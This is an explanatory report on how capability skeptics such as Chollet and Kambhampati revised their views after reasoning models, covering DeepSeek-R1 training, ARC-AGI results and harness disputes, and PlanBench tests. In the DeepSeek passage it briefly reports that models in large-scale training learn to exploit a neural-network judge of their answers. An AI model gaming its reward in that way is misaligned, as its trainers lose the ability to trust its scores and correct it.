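# How machine learning's capability skeptics revised their views after reasoning models, 2024 to 2026

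## What capability skeptics claimed, and what reasoning models changed

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text, and most current AI systems are built on one. Since the early 2020s, machine learning researchers have disagreed about how far this method can go. Several of the companies that build the largest models expect it to lead within years to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. A capability skeptic thinks that current AI methods lack an ability needed for human-level intelligence, or that human-level intelligence is much further off than these companies say.

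Many of the skeptics' best-known arguments predate September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success), and the models learn to write out long working before they answer. Scores on mathematics and programming tests then rose quickly, and by late 2026 AI systems had resolved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

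This report focuses mainly on skeptics who build or test learning systems and who doubted, before o1, that language models would reach human level. François Chollet created Keras, a programming library for neural networks, and the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test adaptation to new problems. Subbarao Kambhampati runs a group at Arizona State University that tests whether models can plan. Yann LeCun is a pioneer of deep learning, Richard Sutton of reinforcement learning, and Rodney Brooks of robotics. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, examine whether claims about AI hold up when tested. Two others fit this description less well and serve as comparisons: Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who founded a machine learning company, and Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist best known for work on quantum computing.

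### Three claims from 2022 to mid-2024

In these years, skeptics repeatedly claimed that models retrieve patterns and do not reason, that scaling up training on text would stall, and that benchmark scores reflect memorised answers.

The retrieval claim was based on experiments. In 2022, Kambhampati's group tested GPT-3 on problems like those in planning competitions, including Blocks World, where the solver must restack blocks into a required arrangement. The results contradicted the optimistic anecdotes of the time. GPT-4 later solved 30% of the Blocks World problems. To test whether the improvement came from planning or from a bigger store of examples, the group renamed the actions and objects but kept the logic of each problem the same. GPT-4's score fell sharply, although ordinary planning programs have no trouble with the renamed problems. Kambhampati (2024) concluded in *Can Large Language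 Models Reason and Plan?* that LLMs perform "universal approximate retrieval", rebuilding a likely answer word by word from patterns in their training text. He still recommended using them to propose plans, provided that a separate program checked each one.

Chollet made a different distinction in June 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that people use "reasoning" to mean two things. One is recognising the type of problem, retrieving a stored template and filling in the new values. The other is assembling a new procedure out of pieces when there is no template, which he called program synthesis. Chollet granted that LLMs retrieve templates very well but denied that they do program synthesis. On his account, a bigger model is more skilful because it holds more templates, but it is no more intelligent.

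The stalling claim was a reply to the "scaling laws" that Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, reported in 2020. They found that a model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and computation. The curve is a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by roughly the same proportion. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a March 2022 essay in Nautilus, Marcus replied that these laws are only observations that might not hold forever. He compared them with Moore's law, the long trend in computer chips that had arguably slowed. He thought returns might already be diminishing on measures such as truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also argued that predicting words differs from comprehension. If so, even an unbroken curve would prove little. Testing whether the curve breaks requires different evidence from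 testing whether it measures anything that matters, but the debate has often treated these as the same question.

The clearest evidence of memorised answers came in 2023 from *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an article in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil. GPT-4 had reportedly scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam. The article cited a finding by the programmer Horace He that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the contest website Codeforces, but none out of ten recent ones. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. In Narayanan and Kapoor's own trials, the model regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 and solved none from after 12 September. These results cast doubt on the test scores as evidence of reasoning, but they don't show that GPT-4 couldn't reason, since a system that can reason may also have seen a test's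 answers.

### How a reasoning model works

Developers build a reasoning model from an ordinary language model, a network that has learned to predict text. Before o1, they usually finished training such a network by showing it good answers written by people and rewarding the responses people preferred. Researchers could already get better answers from the finished model without changing it. From 2022, they prompted models to write intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought. They also sampled many answers to one question and took the most common. According to Stanford lecture slides (2026), this voting raised the score of one model, Minerva, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, with the gain flattening out before 100 samples. Both techniques use more test-time compute, which is computation done while answering a question rather than during training.

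OpenAI described o1's training only in outline. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The simplest model in that paper was R1-Zero.

1. The researchers picked checkable problems, meaning problems whose answers a machine can verify, such as a mathematics question with a definite result or a programming task with test cases.
2. For each problem the model wrote 16 separate attempts, with the working in one marked section and the final answer in another.
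3. A program scored every attempt. A correct answer earned a reward, and so did the required layout. Nothing rewarded or penalised the content of the working.
4. The algorithm compared each attempt with the rest of its group. An attempt with reward $r_i$ received an "advantage" of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

5. The algorithm then adjusted the network to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with limits on how far one update could go. Training ran for 10,400 such steps, each with 32 problems.

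Ignoring the layout reward, suppose four of the sixteen attempts are right and earn 1, while the other twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method can therefore strengthen only what the model already does occasionally, although success on easier problems may later help it solve harder ones.

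R1-Zero's written reasoning grew during training to hundreds and then thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words), though nobody had instructed it to write at length. It also began to go back over its own steps, and its use of the word "wait" suddenly jumped. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and voting among 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The researchers avoided using a second neural network to judge the answers because they had found that a model in large-scale training learns to exploit such a judge. That choice limited R1-Zero's training to subjects where a rule can determine whether an answer is correct.

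OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of AIME math problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. With 1,000 attempts per problem and a learned scoring function to choose among them, o1 solved 93%. Its accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per question. But on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which GPT-4o already scored 88%, o1 gained less than three points, and human raters did not prefer the preview version of o1 on some language tasks.

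That unevenness persisted. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trend lines to four measures of progress. On three, all of which focus heavily on mathematics and programming, reasoning models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, which allows a model five attempts at a piece of code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Every model that Epoch AI lists as setting a record between the end of March 2025 and early March 2026 is a reasoning model.

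### What this did to the three claims

The new method bears most directly on the retrieval claim. Kambhampati had written in March 2024 that nothing in the training or use of LLMs suggested a capacity for principled reasoning, which often requires a search through possibilities. Reasoning models are trained and used differently. Their training favours whatever working leads to a right answer, and in use they can try an approach, abandon it and try another before answering. His premise therefore no longer described the newest systems, but his conclusion could still hold, because practice on many checkable problems might only give a model better templates. The advantage formula is consistent with this, since it reinforces what the model can already sometimes do. Chollet could defend his position differently. When Patel suggested that adaptive computation was a fairly simple addition to a large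 model, he replied that it was "everything". Having taken that view in June 2024, he could accept a striking result from a reasoning model and still maintain that he had been right about earlier models.

Reasoning models' results only partly address the objection that models memorise answers. If an exam leaked into the training text, changing the training method doesn't fix that. But R1-Zero had been pretrained on the same text when it scored 15.6% as when it scored 77.9%, so answers memorised from that text cannot easily account for the difference. Practice problems that resemble the exam might account for some of it, and fresh questions are still the better test.

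Reasoning models don't refute the claim that pretraining gains were stalling, because that claim concerns an earlier stage of training. Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss (a model's error in predicting text) does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. In late 2024 the claim looked strong. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor recounted three successive news reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. Marcus wrote in Fortune in February 2025 that he had always known scaling could not last. In another essay from early 2025, he counted the turn to test-time compute as a point in his favour, since he had predicted in 2022 that the field would need techniques beyond pure LLMs.

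A later comparison partly supports him. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3, the successor to o1, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that later methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. Both accounts fit the o3 result, which needed a capable base model and something that more text had not supplied.

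The evidence has since turned against the skeptics' prediction that the curve would flatten. Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's base models back to GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The logarithm of perplexity, another form of the same error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, saw this as some confirmation, at last, from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining had not plateaued. The figures come from one company and one test set, OpenAI's own code. They do not bear on Marcus's other argument, that a model can predict text well without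 understanding it.

### Four things a skeptic can revise

A skeptic who takes such evidence seriously may change any of four things, and a headline saying that someone has "changed their mind about AI" rarely makes clear which.

One thing a skeptic can revise is their timeline, the date by which they expect human-level AI. For example, a hypothetical roboticist might have expected it around 2060 in 2023, but around 2035 by 2026.

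Skeptics can also revise their explanation of how the systems work. For example, a lecturer who used to teach that models look up stored solutions might now teach that reward training has led them to search for new ones, but still expect human-level AI in 2060.

The list of things that models cannot do can also change. Suppose an engineer's 2023 list includes "write a correct program of 500 lines", and in 2026 he replaces that with "learn a new job over several months". His list is as long as before, and it would be a mistake to infer a new forecast date from it.

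The last is the risk estimate, a stated probability or clear verbal judgment that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. For example, a professor might raise hers from one in a thousand to one in twenty because a laboratory's safety test went badly, without changing her timeline. A colleague who expects people to keep control of AI could bring his timeline forward by decades without changing his risk estimate.

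Skeptics sometimes adopt a new explanation that lets them keep an old timeline. For example, someone who predicted that LLMs would never plan, and who now says reasoning models are no longer really LLMs, has kept the prediction by changing what it covers. That description of the technology may be sound, but the skeptic would still need a separate forecast of when the new kind of system will reach human level.

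### New tests and moved goalposts

In September 2026, after news of an AI-assisted solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, Aaronson (2026) described a "neverending shell game" in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. People dismiss each achievement, he writes, deny that they ever doubted it, and name another feat that would really impress them. Twenty years earlier, he and his colleagues used to say that the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and solved problems of this rank, and he writes that he was wrong by that standard.

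The complaint about moving goalposts is fair to some skeptics and unfair to others. A test measures an ability only indirectly, and a system may pass it in a way the designer did not foresee. Devising a better test is then good practice. Kambhampati introduced the renamed blocks as a new test after GPT-4 had done better on the old one. The new test was legitimate because a system that planned would score differently from one that relied on retrieval, and conventional planning programs served as a control. Skeptics move the goalposts when the test that was supposed to decide their claim goes against it, they keep the claim unchanged, and nobody had said beforehand that this kind of pass would not count.

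The two cases can look the same to an outsider because in both the skeptic says the old test measured the wrong thing. An outsider can tell them apart if the skeptic wrote down a prediction beforehand. The skeptic has to have specified the test, the score, the date, any exceptions, and what they would conclude from a pass.

In June 2024, Patel asked Chollet what it would mean if the biggest model of a year later scored 80% on ARC-AGI. Chollet doubted that this would happen, and said that a score achieved by training on millions of similar puzzles would still be memorisation. He said he would change his mind if he saw a "critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the spot to a task unlike anything in its training data. His doubt about the score proved wrong within about six months, when OpenAI's o3 reached roughly 87% at its more expensive setting. Whether models have met his broader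 condition is harder to judge, because he attached no number to "critical mass" and outsiders cannot search a company's training data to see which tasks are new.

Aaronson's standard refers to definite events, but he presents it as a paraphrase of what people used to say, which is weaker evidence than a dated text. Marcus published a dated essay, in which he wrote that scaling laws might not hold forever. He gave no deadline, so no loss curve can count against that remark. His claim in the same essay that deep learning was perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns is easier to test, and four more years of falling loss and rising scores count against it.

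## François Chollet and the ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's change of timeline is the easiest to trace, because he had built a test for the ability he thought language models lacked. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. By this definition, a program that plays superb chess after millions of practice games is highly skilled, but it is intelligent only to the extent that it could learn an unfamiliar game quickly. He published the first ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, the same year. In June 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize, an annual contest offering more than $1 million for systems that could solve the puzzles. Entrants had to make their methods public to receive prize money.

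### What a puzzle tests

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Here is an invented example, simpler than a typical ARC puzzle, with digits standing for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

```
          Pair 1         Pair 2         Test
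Input     3 0 0 0        0 0 0 0        0 7 7 0
          0 0 5 5        6 6 6 0        0 7 0 0
          0 0 5 5        0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0
          0 0 0 0        0 0 0 8        4 0 0 0

Output    0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0           ?
          0 0 3 3        8 8 8 0
          0 0 3 3        0 0 0 0
          0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0
```

The first pair fits several rules. Every 5 might become a 3, or a shape might take the colour of whatever is in the top-left corner. The second pair rules out both, because it contains no 5s and its top-left corner is empty. In both pairs, the larger shape takes the colour of the lone cell, which then disappears. Applying this rule to the test grid turns the three 7s into 4s and empties the bottom-left corner.

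ARC puzzles require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count, which a child of four or five already has. He told Patel that a smart adult should get 90 to 95% of the puzzles right, and that average people had scored about 85%. Memory helps little because each puzzle has its own rule. A short Python program could express any of these rules, so Chollet argued that language models should be able to solve ARC if they could assemble new programs at all, "however simple".

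In 2024, AI models mostly could not solve the ARC-AGI puzzles. Chollet's explanation was that a neural network is in effect a very large curve fitted to its training data, so it gives good answers close to that data and poor ones far from it. More data widens the range in which it answers well, so he could say, as he had for years, that scaling up deep learning would keep improving results but would not lead to AGI. Searching through possible programs, by contrast, can find a general rule from one or two examples, but the number of candidate programs grows exponentially with their length. He proposed a hybrid in which a search procedure assembles programs and a neural network suggests which pieces to try next.

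Jack Cole, the leading ARC competitor at the time, had reached about 35% with a small language model of 240 million parameters. He trained it on millions of generated puzzles, then adjusted its weights separately for each test puzzle. Chollet said such a model scored 1 or 2% without this last step. He took Cole's result as a sign that ordinary LLMs, whose weights stayed fixed while they answered, needed some way to adapt to the problem in front of them.

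Patel said that his optimistic friends also thought scaling was not enough, but expected companies to supply the rest within a couple of years, for example by using reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that ended in correct answers. Chollet's intuition was that this was "the very hard and unobvious part", so the two sides disagreed more about how long the missing part would take to build than about what it was.

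In the same conversation, Chollet called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. He said OpenAI had set progress back by perhaps five to ten years, because it had led laboratories to stop publishing their best research and had drawn money and people into a single approach. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated that remark in October 2026, but Chollet made it before o1, so it does not show what he thought of the models of 2026.

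### o3 and the first test

No entry in the first contest reached the 85% required for the main prize. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best competition score on ARC-AGI-1 had risen from 33% to 55.5%. Scores had risen at much the same pace on a separate leaderboard that admitted the largest commercial LLMs and allowed about a thousand times as much computation. At that point, neither bigger models nor more computing power seemed to give much advantage.

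On 20 December 2024 Chollet announced that o3 had scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. It had taken four years to get from GPT-3's 0% to the 5% that GPT-4o scored earlier in 2024. In the announcement, which Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". He added, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

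Chollet accepted that o3 was adapting to new tasks, which is the ability he had said LLMs lacked. Two points could have supported a less generous judgement, but he treated neither as a reason to dismiss the result. First, OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, which recalls his June warning about memorisation. Second, o3 scored above 80% only with 172 times as much computation, which raised its score by fewer than 12 percentage points. That is a serious weakness for someone who defines intelligence as efficiency.

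Two and a half weeks later, in January 2025, Chollet qualified that concession. He wrote that ARC-AGI-1 was the simplest test he could devise of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, as distinct from stored knowledge. Failing it, in his account, meant that a system had almost none of this ability. Passing it meant that the system had some, but not that it was close to human intelligence.

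### The second test falls in a year

ARC-AGI-2 kept the coloured-grid format but made solvers combine several ideas in one puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on that year's contest, describes a study in which people with no training could solve all of the tasks. GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 scored 0% and o3 scored 1 to 2%, according to *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, The Decoder's account of a talk he gave in 2025. The o3 that had matched people on the first test was a specialised version, so the two o3 scores may not come from the same configuration. Even so, the drop was large enough to support Chollet's January remark that o3's ability to adapt was real but did not extend far.

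The 2025 contest ran from March to November and drew entries from 1,455 teams. The winner scored 24.03% on the private test at a cost of $0.20 per task. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports from the results of 4 December that Yi-Chia Chen, under the team name Fields Model, achieved the top score a year later with 91.25%, and that three other teams also passed 85%. All the winning systems are open source and run without an internet connection. The result won Chen the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, as EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports.

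Large commercial models had reached that level earlier. When ARC Prize launched its third test in March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* already described the first two as effectively saturated. Much of the credit went to scaffolding, the software that people build around a model. The contest result is nevertheless more impressive by Chollet's own standard, because contestants can spend so little on computing. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the limit as $50 for 120 tasks, about 42 cents each. In 2024, o3 had needed far more than that to pass an easier test.

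*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such system, a highly placed entry. Frieder compressed an open LLM with 176 billion parameters to run on four modest graphics cards for twelve hours. For each puzzle, several copies of the model write programs that might turn the inputs into the outputs, then run them to check. A further step inspects the candidate solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

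Frieder's system seems to closely resemble the hybrid that Chollet described in 2024. It writes a program for each puzzle and checks it against the examples, using suggestions from a neural network. But that network is an LLM, which also writes the programs. Chollet was largely right that program search would matter. His description of LLMs as an off-ramp looks less accurate, at least for this test, because Frieder reached a high score by building on one. Another 2026 entry supports Chollet's claim that the puzzles need little knowledge. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, more than the previous year's winner scored on the private test.

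### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third test, launched in March 2026, replaces static puzzles with small games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes games in which the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The player has to act, see what changes, guess the goal and plan how to reach it, revising the guess when something unexpected happens.

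The score measures both whether a system wins and how efficiently it learns. For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the system took with the number taken by people who were also new to the game. A system gets 100% only if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. This comes closer to Chollet's 2019 definition than the earlier tests did, because a system that succeeds by trying everything scores poorly.

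At the launch, the best leading model scored about 0.5% on the semi-private set, the games ARC Prize uses for its official results. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test.

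### What a model may remember

OpenAI had started the argument in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, so its score of 7.8% on simple puzzle games seemed odd. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans or deductions behind them. When the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also cut off the oldest part.

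OpenAI's researchers turned on two settings that the company uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, summarises old history instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

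ARC Prize chose a plain harness with no special features because it makes a model's weaknesses easier to see and lets every company's model play under the same conditions. OpenAI replied that its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning in view and that customers use them that way, so a test that removes that reasoning measures a setup nobody would deploy. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a question about whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already provided.

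The claim in that headline is weaker than it looks, because the two scores cannot be used to tell which model was better. OpenAI's 38.3% is from the public games, while the 30.2% for Opus 5 was about four times the previous record of 7.8%, which suggests that it comes from the semi-private set. Under the official harness, Sol scored nearly twice as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones.

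Chollet answered that a harness is not acceptable if people have built it for ARC-AGI-3 or if it contains knowledge of the test's format, but that general settings any customer can switch on are fine. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

Zeng and colleagues' own harness, Schema, shows why Chollet drew the line there. It makes a model write out each game's mechanism as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use the program to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the same public games where it had scored 13.3% and then 38.3%, although some of the gain came from replaying the weakest games at a higher setting and keeping the better score. The model's weights were unchanged, but Schema supplied a method for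 learning the games, and on Chollet's definition, working out how to learn a game is a large part of what the test is supposed to measure.

By September ARC Prize was publishing results under two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it has chosen to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and compacts long histories. Faisal gives further scores from the December results:

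| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | no score given |

GPT-6 Astra's better result also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. ARC Prize ran the model at several levels of reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, the level made almost no difference, and scores stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% from medium to maximum. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 38.6% at medium to 62.7% at maximum. Longer thinking before each move seems to have partly made up for the reasoning the model had lost. Fable 5.2's 81.2% shows that a model can score well with notes alone if it keeps the right ones.

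The Standard harness is a reasonable way to compare companies, but the Provider Adapter seems the better test of whether a system can acquire a new skill efficiently, which was Chollet's original question. A person playing an unfamiliar game remembers what she worked out ten moves ago, and a harness that deletes a model's earlier reasoning removes some of the learning that the test is meant to measure. The best objection to the Provider Adapter is that outsiders cannot inspect the preserved reasoning, so they have to trust that it contains only what the model worked out during play.

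With the better memory, Astra met the standard that ARC Prize had set in March. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also noticed that Astra tended to turn each game into a compact set of logical rules and use its own shorthand to track the state of play. In other words, it built a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict the effects of its actions. People had designed a harness in July to make models do this, and two months later Astra did it without one.

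Scores in the offline contest are slightly lower. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%, and Frieder's entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using one graphics card for nine hours. Frieder's model, which was not trained on the test games, tries short bursts of actions and records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files it can consult later. The $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

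### What Chollet revised, and what he kept

In August 2025 Chollet said that he expected AGI in about five years, having previously expected it in about ten. This was his one large revision, and it came after o3 and before ARC-AGI-3 existed. In spring 2026 he predicted AGI in the early 2030s, which is the same as his August 2025 forecast or very slightly later. Models had also mastered ARC-AGI-2 by then, but this does not appear to have changed his forecast.

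Chollet uses a demanding definition of AGI. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system could fall well short of that and still transform the economy. Chollet told Patel in 2024 that memorisation alone could automate almost anything, as long as the work never changed. His forecast of AGI in the early 2030s is therefore compatible with very large effects on employment before then. Someone with a looser definition might expect the same events but give an earlier date for AGI.

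The conversation with Patel also suggests why Chollet's timeline would shorten so much. Chollet had thought that LLMs lacked a way to adapt while answering and that building one would be hard. OpenAI released o1 three months later and had o3's results within six months. DeepSeek's published method, which rewards reasoning that ends in correct answers, is close to what Patel's friends had predicted. Chollet was much more accurate about what LLMs lacked than about how hard it would be to build, and misjudging the difficulty was a good reason to revise his timeline.

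Chollet still maintains that scaling up training on text is insufficient. In his 2025 talk he noted that GPT-4.5, a far larger model than its predecessors, scored only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1, where people score above 95%. He attributed the progress since 2024 to what he calls test-time adaptation, methods that let a system change its own state to suit the problem it is working on. Cole's fine-tuning does this by altering the model's weights, but a reasoning model can also adapt with its weights unchanged, because the reasoning it has already written influences what it writes next.

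Chollet singled out Cole's method for the same reason in June 2024, six months before OpenAI's o3 result, so he did not invent this explanation in response to o3. The explanation is also testable. It implies that a model that answers immediately, with no written working and no adjustment, should do poorly on new ARC tests however large it is, and the 2025 scores for GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 are consistent with this. A weakness is that "adaptation" can mean fine-tuning, written reasoning, program search or notes in a file, so nearly any system that passes will have used some form of it.

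Chollet still claims that scaling alone is not enough, which is less controversial than it may sound. Patel's optimistic friends had already accepted in 2024 that scaling had to be combined with something else, so o3 does not count against them. The companies' methods have changed so much that Chollet's continued criticism of scaling is not a rejection of what they do now.

In its December 2025 results, ARC Prize (2025) ranked reasoning systems with the invention of LLMs in importance, but said that AGI still required new ideas. The *ARC Prize 2025* report, published in January 2026 and co-written by Chollet, argued that these systems still reason well only in areas their knowledge covers. This is a milder form of his 2024 objection that LLMs retrieve solutions rather than build them, since by 2026 he granted that the newer systems do build solutions within the areas they know.

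Chollet has given no new date for AGI since GPT-6 Astra's result. His most recent relevant remark, from September 2026, concerns his prediction in a 2021 thread that almost every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Mehta (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, reports that Chollet said this idea was "looking obvious by the day" and that Musk replied that the timeline was conservative. Chollet's remark is about the role of computing in science, and reading it as a forecast of AGI would be a stretch.

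### Has he moved the goalposts?

Critics can point out that once models pass an ARC test, a harder one appears. ARC Prize answers that the series exists to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so the tests have to change as AI improves.

The dates partly support this answer. Chollet was already preparing ARC-AGI-3 when the best models scored 1 or 2% on ARC-AGI-2, so he did not devise it to rescue a claim from a result he disliked. He had also warned in June 2024, before any model came close, that brute force might beat ARC. When o3 passed, he changed his description of what models can do and, within eight months, his forecast, whereas people who move goalposts usually change neither.

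Another of Chollet's answers in that interview is harder to reconcile with his later position. Patel asked whether a model that reached 80% within a year would put us on track for AGI, and Chollet answered, "Quite possibly, yes." In January 2025, after o3 had done it, he wrote that passing showed rather little about how close a system was to human intelligence. The two statements can both hold, since a system may be on track for AGI and still be far from it. Chollet had also specified that the model should not have trained on material designed to anticipate the test, a condition o3 partly breached by using the public training puzzles. But his first answer gave listeners reason to expect a stronger reaction to a pass than the January post expressed, and he was tougher on the test after a model had passed it.

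His other forecasts from June 2024 have a mixed record. He was wrong about how hard it would be to make models adapt while they answer. He was right that scaling alone would leave models that answer immediately far behind people on ARC, and partly right about the hybrid design. He also predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years than there were then, which can't be checked until mid-2029.

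A high score can refute a specific claim about what models cannot do, as o3's did, but not the general claim that a gap remains. As long as designers can find something that people do better than machines, there will be another test, and no result on an earlier one can show that the gap has closed. Chollet's forecast of the early 2030s is easier to test because it gives a date that doesn't depend on new benchmarks.

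ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not only known ones. The first three tests all relied on a comparison with ordinary, untrained people. ARC-AGI-4 will continue the same project if ordinary people can do its tasks too. But if the tasks require originality that most people rarely show, the foundation will be asking more of machines than its own definition of AGI requires, and the complaint about moving the goalposts will be much harder to answer.

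## Planning and abstraction researchers who retested the models

Kambhampati also based his doubts on his own experiments, as did Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who has studied analogy since graduate school. A high score would not have resolved either researcher's doubts, because they also wanted to know how a model reached its answers.

### Stacking blocks in disguise

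The block-stacking problems come from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that Kambhampati's group built. In one example with four blocks, yellow is on orange, red is on blue, and the goal is to put orange on red. The solver can lift only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. GPT-4 found a valid plan of six steps, two more than necessary, because it also took red off blue.

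The group calls its renamed problems the "mystery" version. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues reprint a problem of this kind in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025). In its vocabulary, where "c craves a" means that c is on top of a, the shortest plan for the four blocks looks like this:

| Plain version | Mystery version |
|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from orange | Feast d from c |
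| Put down yellow | Succumb d |
| Pick up orange | Attack c |
| Stack orange on red | Overcome c from a |

The group later added another version that replaces the words with random strings, in case the mystery vocabulary had itself leaked into training data.

In February 2024, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Letting GPT-4 criticise its own answers didn't help. On graph colouring, a standard logic puzzle, it made the results worse, because GPT-4 failed to recognise correct colourings it had already found and carried on to wrong ones. The group also argued more generally that a language model cannot be doing principled reasoning, because it spends the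 same time on each word however hard the question is.

### o1 takes the test

Seven months later, o1 came out. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, had results within about a week ("LRM" stands for large reasoning model). Each version of the test had 600 problems with three to five blocks, and these are the scores when the prompt contained no solved example:

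| System | Plain | Mystery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.6% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| Fast Downward (a planning program) | 100% | 100% |

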